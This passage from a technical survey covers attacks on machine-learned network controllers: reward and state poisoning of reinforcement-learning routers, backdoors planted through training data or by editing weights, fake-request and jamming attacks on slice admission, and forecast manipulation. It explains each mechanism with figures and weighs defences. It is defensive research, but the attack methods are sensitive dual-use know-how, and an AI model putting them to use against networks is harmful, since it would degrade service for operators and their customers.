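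Several controllers may also train one model together. In federated learning, each site trains on its own data and sends only its weight changes to a server, which combines them. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024) considers fake base stations that join such a scheme. In one earlier attack, the fake participants multiply their changes by a factor such as a million to outweigh everyone else's. A server can easily spot changes that large, and the attack proposed in the paper calculates its changes more carefully. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), false labels at some nodes gradually corrupted the learning of others several hops away.

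Finally, an intruder who reaches the model store can change the file that holds the weights.

### How a false reward spreads

DRSIR's Q-learning update, rewritten for a reward that training maximises instead of a cost, is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose an attacker adds 1 to the reward $r$. A single update then leaves the estimate for that state and action too high by $\alpha$. When the learner next updates an action that leads to this state, the inflated estimate enters the term $\gamma \max Q$, so part of the error spreads to the earlier action's estimate even though the reward there was accurate.

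If the reward in one state is always wrong by 1, the estimated value of a decision that leads there $k$ steps later is eventually wrong by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a decision five steps earlier is off by 0.59. With DRSIR's discount factor of 0.1, it is off by only 0.00001. When the reward is wrong by 1 at every step, the errors add up:

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

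This is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$, 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, and about 1.1 for DRSIR.

A constant error in the reward is harmless in a task that never ends. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every action by 10, so their ranking does not change. To do damage, an attacker has to make the error depend on the action. Suppose path A earns 1 per step and path B earns 0.8, which makes them worth 10 and 8. If an attacker subtracts 0.3 from the reward whenever the router uses A, the router's estimate of A falls to 7 and it switches to B.

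*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes a poisoning attack on a learned wireless controller. The attacker waits until the controller is doing well, then reverses the sign of the reward or shrinks it, so that good actions look bad. Shrinking every reward by the same factor would leave the ranking of actions unchanged, so the attack depends on choosing the right moments.

### An agent that isolates machines

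The main poisoning experiments on an SDN concern an agent that protects a server by isolating compromised nodes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), Han, Rubinstein and colleagues emulated a network of 32 nodes and 48 links run by the open-source controller OpenDaylight. An intruder holds three nodes and spreads from neighbour to neighbour towards the server. At each step, the agent receives 80 bits showing whether each node is compromised and whether each link is up. It can isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the server elsewhere or do nothing. Its reward falls as more nodes are compromised or lose contact with the server. Without poisoning, two agents trained with different algorithms saved 21 and 20 nodes.

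The researchers first reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, choosing those that most increased the learner's error. This delayed training, sometimes by a lot, but the agents still learned the best actions. Falsifying the states did far more harm. In each new state, the attacker made one healthy node look compromised and one compromised node look healthy, choosing the pair that made the agent's best action look worst. The agents then saved only 3.3 and 4.9 nodes on average.

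This doesn't show that false rewards are a minor problem, because the reward attack altered at most one experience in twenty, whereas the state attack could alter every one. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also corrupted rewards at only a small fraction of training steps, yet their agents learned poor policies. They tested their attacks on standard control problems instead of networks, and they aimed to teach a bad policy, whereas Han and colleagues aimed to increase the training error.

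The figures of 3.3 and 4.9 are for an unusually powerful attacker, who could read the model during training and falsify any node. When the attacker could falsify only two chosen nodes in each direction, the agents still saved fewer than half the nodes. Keeping the model secret gave little protection, because an attacker with no access to it did almost as well by planning the attack on a surrogate model, even one trained with a different algorithm.

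Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, tested attacks on a network of 100 nodes and 172 links. The attacker could see only 34 or 51 of the nodes and trained a surrogate model on that partial view. The attacks still worked, and were generally more effective when the attacker saw more of the network.

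The 2018 paper tried a simple defence that raised positive rewards by 5% to encourage actions the attacker was trying to hide. It looked promising in a preliminary test but did not work well on the larger network. The 2019 paper replaced it with an "inversion" defence. The attacker looks for false readings that make the agent's best action look worst. The defender reverses this by looking for changes to the reported state that make that action look best, then trains the agent on the corrected state.

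Against the strongest attack tested, inversion reduced the intruder's success rate in taking the server from almost 100% of runs to less than 30% on average. It helped even when the defender guessed the wrong number of false readings, and it did little harm when there was no attack. But checking every node for every experience slowed training considerably. Inversion also relies on the agent's own value estimates, which may already be poisoned. It would be hard to use on a router, because a false load reading can take any value, whereas a false node status is a single bit that the defender can flip back.

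*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks* (Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen, 2023) describes a similar contest on an emulated SDN with 32 hosts. Poisoning made little difference to one learning algorithm. Against the other, the attacker's wins rose with poisoning from 7 to 9 out of 10 in medium-length games and from 5 to 9 in the longest. With so few games, even the larger increase could be due to chance.

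### Why a backdoor needs so little data

To worsen a router's everyday decisions, poisoned data have to outweigh the honest data. Take the triangle network again, with links of capacity 2 and 1 unit of traffic between each pair of sites. An attacker wants some of the traffic between A and B to pass through C, and therefore sends bursts that raise the A–B traffic to 4 units while the operator is recording. Sending 3/8 of that traffic through C lowers the MLU during a burst from 2 to 1.25, but raises it on ordinary days from 0.5 to about 0.69. If bursts make up a fraction $q$ of the record, a router trained to minimise the average MLU prefers the detour only when

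$$0.75\,q > 0.1875\,(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > 0.2$$

The attacker would have to keep up the bursts for more than a fifth of the recording.

That calculation assumes one fixed split for all conditions, but DOTE can vary the split with recent traffic. If the poisoned examples all share a rare traffic pattern, there are hardly any clean examples to counteract them, so a small number may be enough to train a backdoor into the router, meaning a bad response that only that pattern triggers.

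Ordinary tests miss backdoors because the trigger is absent from the test data. If a trigger appears by chance in one input per million, a test on 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained a clean agent and a backdoored one to cross a grid containing lava. In 1,000 games without the trigger, both succeeded about 95% of the time. When the trigger was present, as lava squares forming a cross, the backdoored agent walked into the lava.

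Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, reported that poisoning 0.001% of the training data was enough for an effective backdoor. Their model classifies each flow as an attack or normal traffic using statistics such as its duration and the gaps between packets. The trigger is an altered value in one or two of those statistics. In the tests with two altered statistics, accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%.

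The headline figure holds for some triggers but not all. Certain pairs of statistics gave near-perfect backdoors at the lowest levels tested, and timing statistics worked better than packet rates. In one set of results for brute-force attacks, 0.001% gave only 28% success:

| Share of training data poisoned | Backdoor success | Success after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
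| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Pruning here means disabling the neurons that react most to the trigger, then retraining briefly on clean data. It nearly always worked, but at 0.005% the backdoor still succeeded 26% of the time.

These percentages are a poor guide to how much data an attacker would need to poison a router. A network that records a traffic matrix every five minutes collects 105,120 in a year, so 0.001% is about one matrix. One machine also contributes only a small share of the traffic in a matrix, though it controls nearly everything about its own flows.

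### Adding a backdoor to a finished model

An attacker who can replace the model or the software that trains it does not need to poison the training data. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, demonstrate both attacks on agents that play Atari games.

InfrectroRL attacks trained models by editing their weights directly. It alters one neuron in each layer so that together these neurons respond only to the trigger and pass a growing signal to the output. The attacker needs no training data and only minutes of computing. Across six games, agents shown the trigger took the attacker's chosen action at least 99% of the time. Without the trigger, they performed at 85 to 100% of the clean agent's level.

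Two leading defences failed to remove this backdoor. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. After treatment with a defence called SHINE, an agent with an older type of backdoor scored 20.9, but the InfrectroRL agent scored −20.4.

The other attack, TrojanentRL, hides in the rollout buffer, the library component that stores an agent's experiences during training. If an operator discovers the backdoor and retrains the agent from scratch with the same library, the new agent will have the backdoor too, even if its neural network has a different design. Vyas and colleagues cite a comparable attack on a software supply chain, in which Python's installer downloaded a malicious package called torchtriton instead of a genuine component of the machine-learning library PyTorch.

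An attacker may also need less control over training than early research assumed. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) question whether an attacker needs access to the victim's weights, observations or rewards to plant a backdoor. Their attacker supplies other agents or parts of the training environment and plants the backdoor through the victim's normal interactions with them.

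### How close the evidence comes to routing

None of these experiments corrupted an SDN controller that chooses routes, and no published demonstration of that has been found. Han's and Borchjes's agents ran on SDN controllers, but they isolated machines rather than choosing routes. The nearest evidence on controlling traffic comes from mobile networks that follow the O-RAN standards, which let operators install control programs called xApps from outside suppliers. Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors in xApps in *How to Poison an xApp*. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) report in *ORAN-DEFEND* that this study showed on a real testbed that such backdoors are feasible.

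Uddin and colleagues tested four types of backdoor on recorded mobile telemetry. Their xApp reads eight measurements over twenty time steps and can only maintain service or degrade it. A router, by contrast, chooses among many traffic splits, most of which are neither clearly good nor clearly harmful.

The mechanisms should still apply to routing. DRSIR's update does not distinguish false measurements from true ones, and an intruder can edit a routing model's weights as easily as a game-playing model's. The size of the damage is unknown, since it depends on the network's spare capacity and whether the attacker can produce the trigger in live telemetry. An attacker who can only send packets might be able to produce the trigger by varying the traffic between two sites over the hour of traffic matrices that DOTE reads.

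### Provenance and signed models

A provenance record lists where each piece of training data came from and how it changed afterward. If an operator learns that one site's telemetry was false, the record shows which data to remove before retraining. The operator has to keep the original data and pay for the retraining. The record cannot show that the data are trustworthy. In the PCAP-Backdoor attack, it would correctly list the attacker's device as the source of the traffic. Federated learning makes provenance harder to track because the central server never receives the data.

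A signature shows that a model file has not changed since the holder of a secret key approved it. If the controller refuses to load unsigned models, it should reject one that an attacker edited after approval, as in InfrectroRL. Like a matching hash, a valid signature does not rule out earlier poisoning, and it does not help if the attacker has the key. A TrojanentRL backdoor would pass the signature check because the operator's own training run creates it, so the operator also needs to verify the training software. Vyas and colleagues call for supply-chain checks and provenance tracking but test neither.

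Signing also conflicts with online learning. Every update changes the weights and invalidates the old signature. If the controller signs each new version automatically, it will sign poisoned versions too.

### Training that tolerates bad data

Adversarial training trains a model on deliberately altered examples so that it learns to cope with them. In their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that such methods usually need substantial computing power and that more sophisticated attacks can still succeed. Training on difficult cases can also worsen ordinary performance, as the Sage experiments showed.

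Checking the range of the rewards takes much less work. For example, a packet-loss figure above 100% is impossible, so the learner can discard it. According to *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, earlier backdoor attacks relied on rewards far outside the natural range and fail once the learner enforces proper limits. The paper also introduces a class of attacks that works within those limits.

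### Scanning for triggers

An operator can search for a trigger before deployment. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) treat this search as a game against the policy. Their program needs no access to the weights. It tries sequences of inputs in a simulator and explores further wherever the policy's reward drops. On a simulated mobile network with well-hidden triggers, it raised the detection rate by more than 61.4 percentage points. It can still miss rare triggers because no search covers every sequence, and its results depend on a trustworthy simulator.

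A defender who has the weights can instead watch for unusual activity inside the neural network. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis recorded the normal range of each neuron during clean games and raised an alarm when too many neurons left their range at once. This caught 92% of the games with triggers and gave false alarms in 3% of those without. At the same rate per decision, a router that makes a decision every five minutes would get about nine false alarms a day. They tested the method only on the lava game.

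Another approach is to clean the inputs while the model runs. Uddin and colleagues find the main directions in which clean telemetry varies, then discard any part of a new reading that lies outside them. This is called projection. Suppose the two-path network splits its traffic evenly, so that the two load readings normally rise and fall together. A trigger that adds 2 to one reading is a change of $(2,0)$, which is the sum of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Projection removes $(1,-1)$, because the readings never normally move apart, and leaves $(1,1)$. The share of a trigger $\Delta$ that lies outside normal variation is

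$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\Delta_\perp$ is the part that projection removes. In this example, $\eta$ is about 0.71. A trigger that added 1 to both readings would have an $\eta$ of 0 and pass through unchanged.

When the triggers lay entirely outside normal variation, projection restored full performance against all four backdoors. When the triggers disturbed the signals that the policy normally relies on, projection fully defeated only one backdoor, with an $\eta$ of 0.985. For the other three, $\eta$ ranged from 0.36 to 0.67 and projection recovered at most 22% of the lost performance. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce clean readings, recovered at least 94% in every case but had to be trained separately.

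An attacker can also poison the defence through the readings it treats as clean. When 10% of those readings contained triggers, recovery from the backdoor that projection had defeated fell from 99.9% to zero. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis found that an earlier version of projection took days to run and failed against a trigger that looked like a normal part of an Atari game. Triggers made from real traffic may be just as hard to remove, because real traffic changes a network's readings in normal ways.

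### Delaying online learning

A controller can hold new data for a day, say, and train a separate copy of the model on whatever passes the checks, instead of learning from each measurement immediately. The operator compares this copy with the approved model on fixed test traffic before installing it, and keeps the old version in case the new one causes problems. Spelter and colleagues' diagnosis compares a suspect model with one trained on a small trusted dataset, and they consider it suitable for this kind of periodic retraining.

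The delay gives staff time to find false telemetry before it reaches the live model. It does not stop an attacker who poisons the data so gradually that each day looks normal. A backdoored copy would also probably pass the comparison, because the test traffic lacks the trigger. None of the experiments above measured how much protection a delay provides.

The effect of delaying learning depends on how the router uses its measurements. DOTE takes recent traffic as an input, so it can respond to a surge without changing its weights, and a day's delay may do little harm. DRSIR has no such input and can respond to congestion only by learning, so with a day's delay it would keep sending traffic down a congested path until the next day.

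## Attacks on decisions to accept or refuse requests

False data can also cause an admission controller to refuse legitimate requests when capacity is available, or to accept so many requests that every customer gets poor service. Wrongful refusals are harder to notice because a refused customer sends no traffic.

### Refusals on a half-empty link

Suppose a link has 10 units of capacity and existing customers use 5. Two new customers request 2 units each and would each pay 2. With probability $q$, another customer will soon request 5 units and pay 20. The controller can accept the two ordinary requests and earn 4, or hold the free capacity and earn $20q$ on average. It should hold the capacity only if $q$ is above 0.2.

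The true value of $q$ is 0.05, so holding the capacity is worth only 1 and the controller should accept both requests. But an attacker has raised the controller's estimate of $q$ to 0.5 by submitting high-value requests and withdrawing them before paying. Holding the capacity now appears to be worth 10, so the controller refuses both requests, and the operator gives up a certain 4 for an expected 1.

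The attack does not trigger congestion alarms because they measure load, which the refusals keep low. The link's utilisation is 0.5 after the refusals, but would have been 0.9 if the controller had accepted both requests. An alarm that counted refusals on uncongested links would be hard to interpret, because a good controller sometimes refuses small requests to keep room for a large one.

The operator could instead compare the demand the controller predicts with the requests that arrive. If a valuable request had a 50% chance of arriving in each period, the probability of ten periods in a row without one would be about 0.1%. This check fails if the attacker lets the controller grant the fake requests, because the predicted demand then seems to arrive.

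Wrongful refusals also happen without an attacker. In simulations of admission to network slices, *Tenant-Aware Slice Admission Control using Neural Networks-Based Policy Agent* (2019) found that a simple comparison rule called Fit rejected too many slices and left resources underused.

Accepting too many requests is easier to notice than wrongly refusing them. Suppose the existing customers are about to raise their use from 5 units to 8, as their contracts allow, but a false forecast shows them staying at 5. The controller accepts both new requests, and demand reaches 12 units on a link that carries 10. If the link drops traffic evenly, every customer loses a sixth of their traffic. The alarm goes off, but the operator cannot remove the new customers without breaking a promise. A hard capacity limit enforced outside the model could have prevented this, but it would not prevent a wrongful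 refusal.

### Fake requests

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021) simulates a base station that divides 11 resource blocks, small portions of radio spectrum, among three users. Each request has a priority weight from 1 to 5. The base station uses Q-learning to choose which requests to serve, and its reward is the total weight of the requests it serves. The attacker sends fake requests as often as one real user does, always with the highest weight, and uses Q-learning to decide how many blocks to request.

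The attack raised the base station's total reward from 1,783 to 2,593, while the part earned from real users fell to 523. An operator who monitored the total reward would think the system had improved. The base station served 85% of the fake requests and 11% of the real ones, measured by weight.

Shi and Sagduyu also attacked three simpler rules. The myopic rule maximises the immediate reward and ignores the future.

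| Admission rule | Reward from real users, no attack | Reward from real users, under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1,786 | 523 | 71% |
| Myopic | 1,422 | 653 | 54% |
| First come, first served | 1,416 | 429 | 70% |
| Random | 1,318 | 483 | 63% |

Q-learning performed best without an attack, but the myopic rule served real users better under attack. Shi and Sagduyu explain that the learned policy holds capacity back from ordinary requests because it expects more high-weight ones, as in the half-empty link example. Replacing the model with a fixed rule is not enough by itself to defend against the attack, because first come, first served lost almost as large a share of its reward as Q-learning and ended with the lowest reward.

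The attack works because anyone can claim a high priority for free, and it doesn't need to be sophisticated. Fake requests that always asked for a single block reduced the real users' reward to 614, nearly as low as the learned attack did. An operator could look for a sender that always claims top priority, but the real users' reward was still only 1,161 when the attacker varied the priority weights evenly from 1 to 5.

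### Jamming accepted requests

An attacker can also let the controller accept real requests and then make them fail. *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing with Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) simulates a jammer that transmits interference on some of a base station's 11 resource blocks. A jammed request earns no reward, so the base station wrongly learns that serving it was a bad decision.

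The jammer cannot see the base station's policy, so it trains a surrogate model with Q-learning. The surrogate observes which blocks are free and chooses which ones to jam. It earns a reward for each failed request, which it detects from the short message that a user's device sends when a transmission fails. The jammer's limit is between 1 and 5 blocks at a time.

The attack lasted 10,000 time slots of 0.23 milliseconds each. The researchers then measured how long the base station's average reward took to return to its normal level of 3.032 per slot:

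| Jammer | Blocks jammed | Recovery time (slots) | Largest drop in average reward | Total reward lost during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1 | 1,038 | 1.447 | 736 |
| Learned | 3 | 1,548 | 1.957 | 1,006 |
| Learned | 5 | 2,038 | 2.714 | 1,410 |
| Random | 5 | 1,202 | 2.273 | 1,141 |

With a budget of 5, the average reward had fallen by about 90%, and recovery took 2,038 slots, or 0.47 seconds. Much of this recovery time probably comes from the method of measurement. Shi and colleagues averaged the reward over the previous 1,000 slots, so just after the attack the average still consisted of slots from the attack. Even a base station that recovered instantly would need about 1,000 slots to clear them. Its average would rise in a straight line, giving an apparent loss of

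$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1{,}000\times 2.714 = 1{,}357$$

That accounts for all but 53 of the reported loss of 1,410, and 53 is about what the base station normally earns in 17 slots. The same calculation accounts for at least 97% of the loss in the table's other rows. The experiment is therefore good evidence of damage during the attack but weak evidence of lasting damage.

*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) studies a similar attack on a base station whose service-level agreements promise each slice a minimum data rate and a minimum share of requests served. Both the base station and the jammer's surrogate use deep neural networks. The surrogate observes the available blocks and receives a reward for each transmission it makes fail. Of the 11 blocks, the mobile broadband slice needs 5, the low-latency slice needs 3, and the slice for connected machines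 such as sensors needs 1.

The jammer has a budget of 5 blocks, enough to jam either broadband alone or the other two slices together. It learned to jam the two smaller slices because that causes more failures. The low-latency slice is also easy to push below its target of having 95% of its requests served over the last 20 slots. It sends a request in 40% of slots, or about 8 in every 20, so a single failure lowers the share served to about 87.5%.

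The two smaller slices had severe violations in the steady state, while broadband was barely affected. After the jamming stopped, broadband recovered first, and the base station's reward eventually returned to normal. Tashman and Cherkaoui plot the lost reward and the recovery time without giving numbers, so neither can be compared precisely with the 2021 results.

The experiment is also a weak test of admission control. The three slices need 9 blocks in total and the base station has 11, so the controller never has to refuse one slice to make room for another. The violations show how jamming breaks promises to customers the controller was right to accept, but not how the controller would choose between customers when capacity is scarce.

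### Changing the forecast

An operator may use a traffic forecast to decide how much capacity to set aside. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, tested whether an attacker could distort such a forecast by changing the real traffic. The researchers, from the IMDEA Networks Institute and a university in Madrid, scored each forecast with a cost measure called α-OMC. If $z$ is the forecast capacity minus the actual traffic, the cost is

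$$C(z)=\begin{cases}\alpha-\delta z & \text{if } z\le 0\\[2pt] \alpha-z/\delta & \text{if } 0<z\le \alpha\delta\\[2pt] z-\alpha\delta & \text{if } z>\alpha\delta\end{cases}$$

The paper sets $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, and scales the traffic so that its peak is about 1. If the actual traffic is 0.5, a forecast of 0.6 incurs no penalty, because it leaves only a small safety margin. A forecast of 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.2 for wasted capacity. A forecast of 0.49 incurs a penalty of just over 1, because it leaves too little capacity to meet the service agreement. Even a tiny shortage therefore incurs roughly the same penalty as wasting a whole peak's worth of capacity.

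The forecasting model takes the six most recent traffic measurements as input. In each interval, the attacker estimates the next traffic value and queries the model, or a surrogate, for its forecasts if current traffic were higher, lower or unchanged. The attacker then chooses the option that leads to the highest cost. The attacker cannot alter past measurements, but each new one affects the next six forecasts.

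On mobile traffic recorded in Milan, changes equal to 10% of peak traffic raised the average cost from 0.13 to 0.31 and shortages from 2.9% to 10.5% of forecasts. Since each shortage costs about 1, the extra shortages account for roughly 0.08 of the 0.18 increase. Wasted capacity and thinner safety margins account for the rest.

If an admission controller relied on these forecasts, high forecasts could make it refuse customers and low forecasts could make it accept too many. Miermont and colleagues measured the attack's effect on the forecasts, but not on admission decisions. On a second dataset, the same attack raised the cost from 0.13 to only 0.23, mainly because the original forecasts left more spare capacity. Keeping more capacity spare is therefore a partial defence, but it leaves less for new customers.

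The attack is harder to carry out than the 10% figure may suggest. The attacker can raise traffic with extra devices, but can lower it only by switching off devices that were already sending. In the experiments, the attacker's forecasts were simulated by adding noise to the true future traffic. A real attacker would need their own forecasting model, and less accurate forecasts made the attack weaker.

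### Gaming and attack

Tenants, the companies that rent network slices, can influence an admission controller without interfering with its data. *Maximize the Long-term Average Revenue of Network Slice Provider via Admission Control* (2023) describes research on tenants who adjust their requests after seeing what others have asked for. Other tenants withdraw requests because the wait is too long, so a withdrawn high-value request isn't proof of an attack.

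Suppose the controller of the 10-unit link refuses any request above 3 units. A customer who needs 4 units can submit two requests for 2 units each. If the contract allows several requests and the customer pays for both, the customer is gaming a poor rule with genuine requests. If the contract allows only one request per customer and the customer opens a second account to submit the other, the customer is deceiving the controller, which is an attack.

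A customer that times its request for when the controller releases reserved capacity is gaming the system, but one that requests capacity it never means to use, so that the controller refuses a rival, is attacking it. Whether overstating a need is an attack also depends on the contract, for example when a customer asks for 8 Gbit/s but needs only 4.

*Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) describes the Rogue Cell attack, in which a mobile operator falsifies telemetry to distort decisions about where to steer traffic and gain an unfair share of resources. The operator may only want better service for its own customers, but this is still an attack rather than gaming because the operator gives the controller false measurements.

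Ordinary training can produce a controller that rewards dishonesty. In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) searched for profitable lies about a request's value, duration or size. At the point in training when a neural network with no safeguards against lying was most exploitable, they found a profitable lie in 43% of the states they checked.

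### Malicious control applications

In O-RAN mobile networks, an xApp from an outside supplier may make admission decisions. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes xApps, which act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, from rApps, which handle slower decisions and have a wider view of the network.

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) describes how a malicious application could get in through a compromised supplier, badly configured access rules or a forged certificate. Once installed, it can use its normal access to a shared data store to read the measurements other applications rely on. It can also learn how those applications respond, and it can insert altered measurements.

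Such an application would not need to generate fake demand. On the 10-unit link, it could change the free-capacity figure from 5 units to 1, and the controller would refuse both 2-unit requests. If only 1 unit were free, a false figure of 5 would make the controller accept more traffic than the link could carry.

Control applications can also interfere with traffic directly. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) describes "Bearer Migration Poisoning", an attack that diverts users' traffic into routing black holes, where it disappears. The proposed defences include access tokens and "zero-trust" controls, which keep checking what each application may do. These defences can keep out an unauthorised application, but a compromised application from an approved supplier may hold a valid token.

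*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) adds an xApp that checks measurement reports for signs of falsification before other applications use them. Applications that need data very quickly can still read the raw reports, but without this protection.

### Switching and mixing policies

Jamming and poisoning are harder when the attacker cannot predict which policy will make the next decision. *Moving Target Defense based Secured Network Slicing System in the O-RAN Architecture* (2023) applies this idea to learned slice admission. The operator trains four models with similar performance but different settings, and picks one at random for each decision. In the simulations, the attacker falsified the observations and rewards of one model during training.

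The attack reduced the performance of an unprotected system by up to 93%, and the paper reports a 70% gain in the admission rate from switching. If one model in four works at 7% of its normal level and the others are unaffected, the expected performance is

$$0.75\times100\% + 0.25\times7\% \approx 77\%$$

This is 70 percentage points above 7%, which matches the reported gain if the paper means percentage points. The defence seems to work by diluting the damage. It would do little against an application that altered the shared data, because all four models would receive the same false figures. The operator must also train and maintain four models.

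In a mixed strategy, the defender chooses among actions at random, using carefully chosen probabilities. Suppose a base station has two channels and a jammer can block one at a time. If the base station always uses the same channel, the jammer can learn to block it every time, but if the base station picks either channel with equal probability, the jammer succeeds only half the time.

*Robust Network Slicing* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2023) extends this to five learned policies. The program records how well each policy has performed under different conditions and calculates how often to use each, so that the opponent gains nothing by changing its strategy. Training also penalises policies for choosing the same channels, which keeps them from becoming nearly identical.

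In simulations with five base stations, a learned jammer reduced the share of requests completed from 95% to 74%. A defence that mixed policies raised this to 85%. When the jammer also mixed its policies, the defence raised completion only from 73% to 79%. Without a jammer, the mixed defence performed as well as a single policy.

Shi and colleagues combined random choices among good actions with two other defences: devices send misleading failure messages to confuse the jammer, and the base station stops learning when its average reward drops by 10%. On a smaller network of 5 blocks, the combination cut the total loss from 418 to 321 when the jammer could jam two blocks, but increased it from 253 to 267 when the jammer could jam one. Stopping learning would not help against the fake-request attack, because that attack raises the total reward.

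### Quotas, prices and verified requests

Quotas limit how much harm one requester can do. In Shi and Sagduyu's simulations, real users kept 89% of their normal reward when the attacker sent 0.1 fake requests per slot, compared with 29% at the original rate of 0.5. But five fake accounts sending 0.1 each would bring the rate back to 0.5, so a quota works only if the operator can tell which requests come from the same customer.

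Fixed shares can also discourage tenants from exaggerating their needs. In *Network Slicing Games* (2016), each tenant has a fixed share of the network and divides it among resources according to its preferences, so claiming more of one resource leaves less of the share for others. Tenants can still adjust their claims in response to congestion, but they cannot increase their total share by claiming that everything is urgent.

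Dehghan and colleagues set prices so that customers do best by stating what a request is really worth to them. Their controller charges each accepted customer a critical payment, which is the lowest stated value at which it would have accepted the request. Suppose the critical payment for a 2-unit request is 3. A customer who values the capacity at 5 pays 3 whether they state 5 or 50. A customer who values it at 1 could get the request accepted by stating 50, but would then pay 3 for capacity worth only 1 to them.

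Customers might also lie about how much capacity they need or for how long. The neural network is designed so that a larger or longer request is never easier to get accepted, which means exaggerating does not lower the price. Understating doesn't help either, because the customer then pays for capacity that is too small or ends too soon to finish the job. In one simulated workload, this controller achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on the total value served, compared with 89.0% for first come, first served.

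The guarantee holds only if each customer makes one request and cannot choose when it arrives. It does not cover a customer who splits a request or waits for a better moment, which Dehghan and colleagues leave for later work. It also depends on customers wanting to profit. A saboteur may be willing to pay, although a price makes a long attack expensive.

Truthful pricing, which gives customers no reason to lie about what they would pay, does not correct a false forecast. On the 10-unit link, the attacker's withdrawn requests raised the apparent value of the free capacity from 1 to 10. A controller that based its price on this value would ask the two ordinary customers for more than the 2 each could offer, and would refuse them both.

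The operator could prevent this by requiring a deposit and letting the controller learn only from requests that customers have paid for and used. Withdrawn requests would then not affect $q$. But the controller would also learn nothing from honest customers who gave up waiting, so it might underestimate demand. Neither of the simulated slicing attacks was tested against a deposit.

### From radio cells to wired networks

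The fake-request attack should carry over best to a wired SDN, because it needs only a controller that does not check whether requests are genuine. But wired operators often know their business customers and bill them, which makes free, anonymous requests less likely. The simulated radio requests lasted at most 10 slots, or 2.3 milliseconds, while a wired reservation might last for months, so an attacker could block capacity for a long time with far fewer requests.

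Recovery times for radio controllers do not apply to wired ones, which may receive requests far less often. In Shi and colleagues' jamming experiment, 30 users generated about 1,500 requests in 1,000 slots, which together lasted less than a quarter of a second. At ten requests a day, a wired controller would take five months to receive that many. If false rewards corrupted its policy, it could take much longer to relearn than the radio controller, even if it needed fewer examples.

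Jamming has no close equivalent on a fibre link, because an outsider cannot broadcast interference onto one customer's share. An attacker could instead make accepted services fail by flooding the link or dropping packets at a compromised switch. A controller that learned from those failures might start refusing similar requests, but the radio experiments do not show how much traffic the attacker would need.

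The forecast attack is harder on larger links because the attacker must control more traffic. To change traffic by 10% of the peak, the attacker must control 10 Gbit/s on a backbone link with a 100 Gbit/s peak, but 100 Mbit/s on an access link with a 1 Gbit/s peak. The attacker also needs to know the current traffic. Miermont and colleagues note that an attacker can estimate a mobile cell's load by listening to unencrypted radio control messages, whereas on a wired link the attacker would need access to telemetry or equipment along the path.

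## Takeover of the controller and misuse by its operators

Switches follow whatever rules the controller installs, so an attacker who controls it does not have to flood links, submit fake requests or deceive a model.

### What control of the controller permits

The simplest order a controller can give a switch is to discard traffic. A flow rule can match one customer's packets and drop them at the first switch they reach.

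A loop affects other customers too. If two switches each hold a rule that sends certain packets to the other, those packets cross the link between them repeatedly until something discards them. A flow of 0.5 Gbit/s that crosses a 10 Gbit/s link 20 times fills it.

The attacker can also overload a chosen link with ordinary traffic, as the 11-and-1 split does on the two-path network, or divert a customer's traffic through a switch where an accomplice copies it and sends it on. The customer might notice a few milliseconds of extra delay. The attacker could instead degrade a customer's service by dropping a small share of its packets, such as one in fifty. Most senders slow down when they lose packets, so the customer's throughput can fall by much more than 2%.

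The maximum link utilisation (MLU) reveals overloads and large loops, but discarding or degrading traffic lowers the load on the links, so the network looks healthier. Diverting traffic may hardly change the MLU. Staff who work with a learned controller may also be used to routes they cannot explain, so they would be less suspicious of an odd detour.

### The Cisco SD-WAN intrusions

On 25 February 2026, Cisco and government agencies disclosed that intruders had been breaking into Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN controllers. A software-defined wide-area network (SD-WAN) applies the SDN design to the links between an organisation's sites. The controller distributes routes and policies to devices at each site, and staff configure the network through a separate manager.

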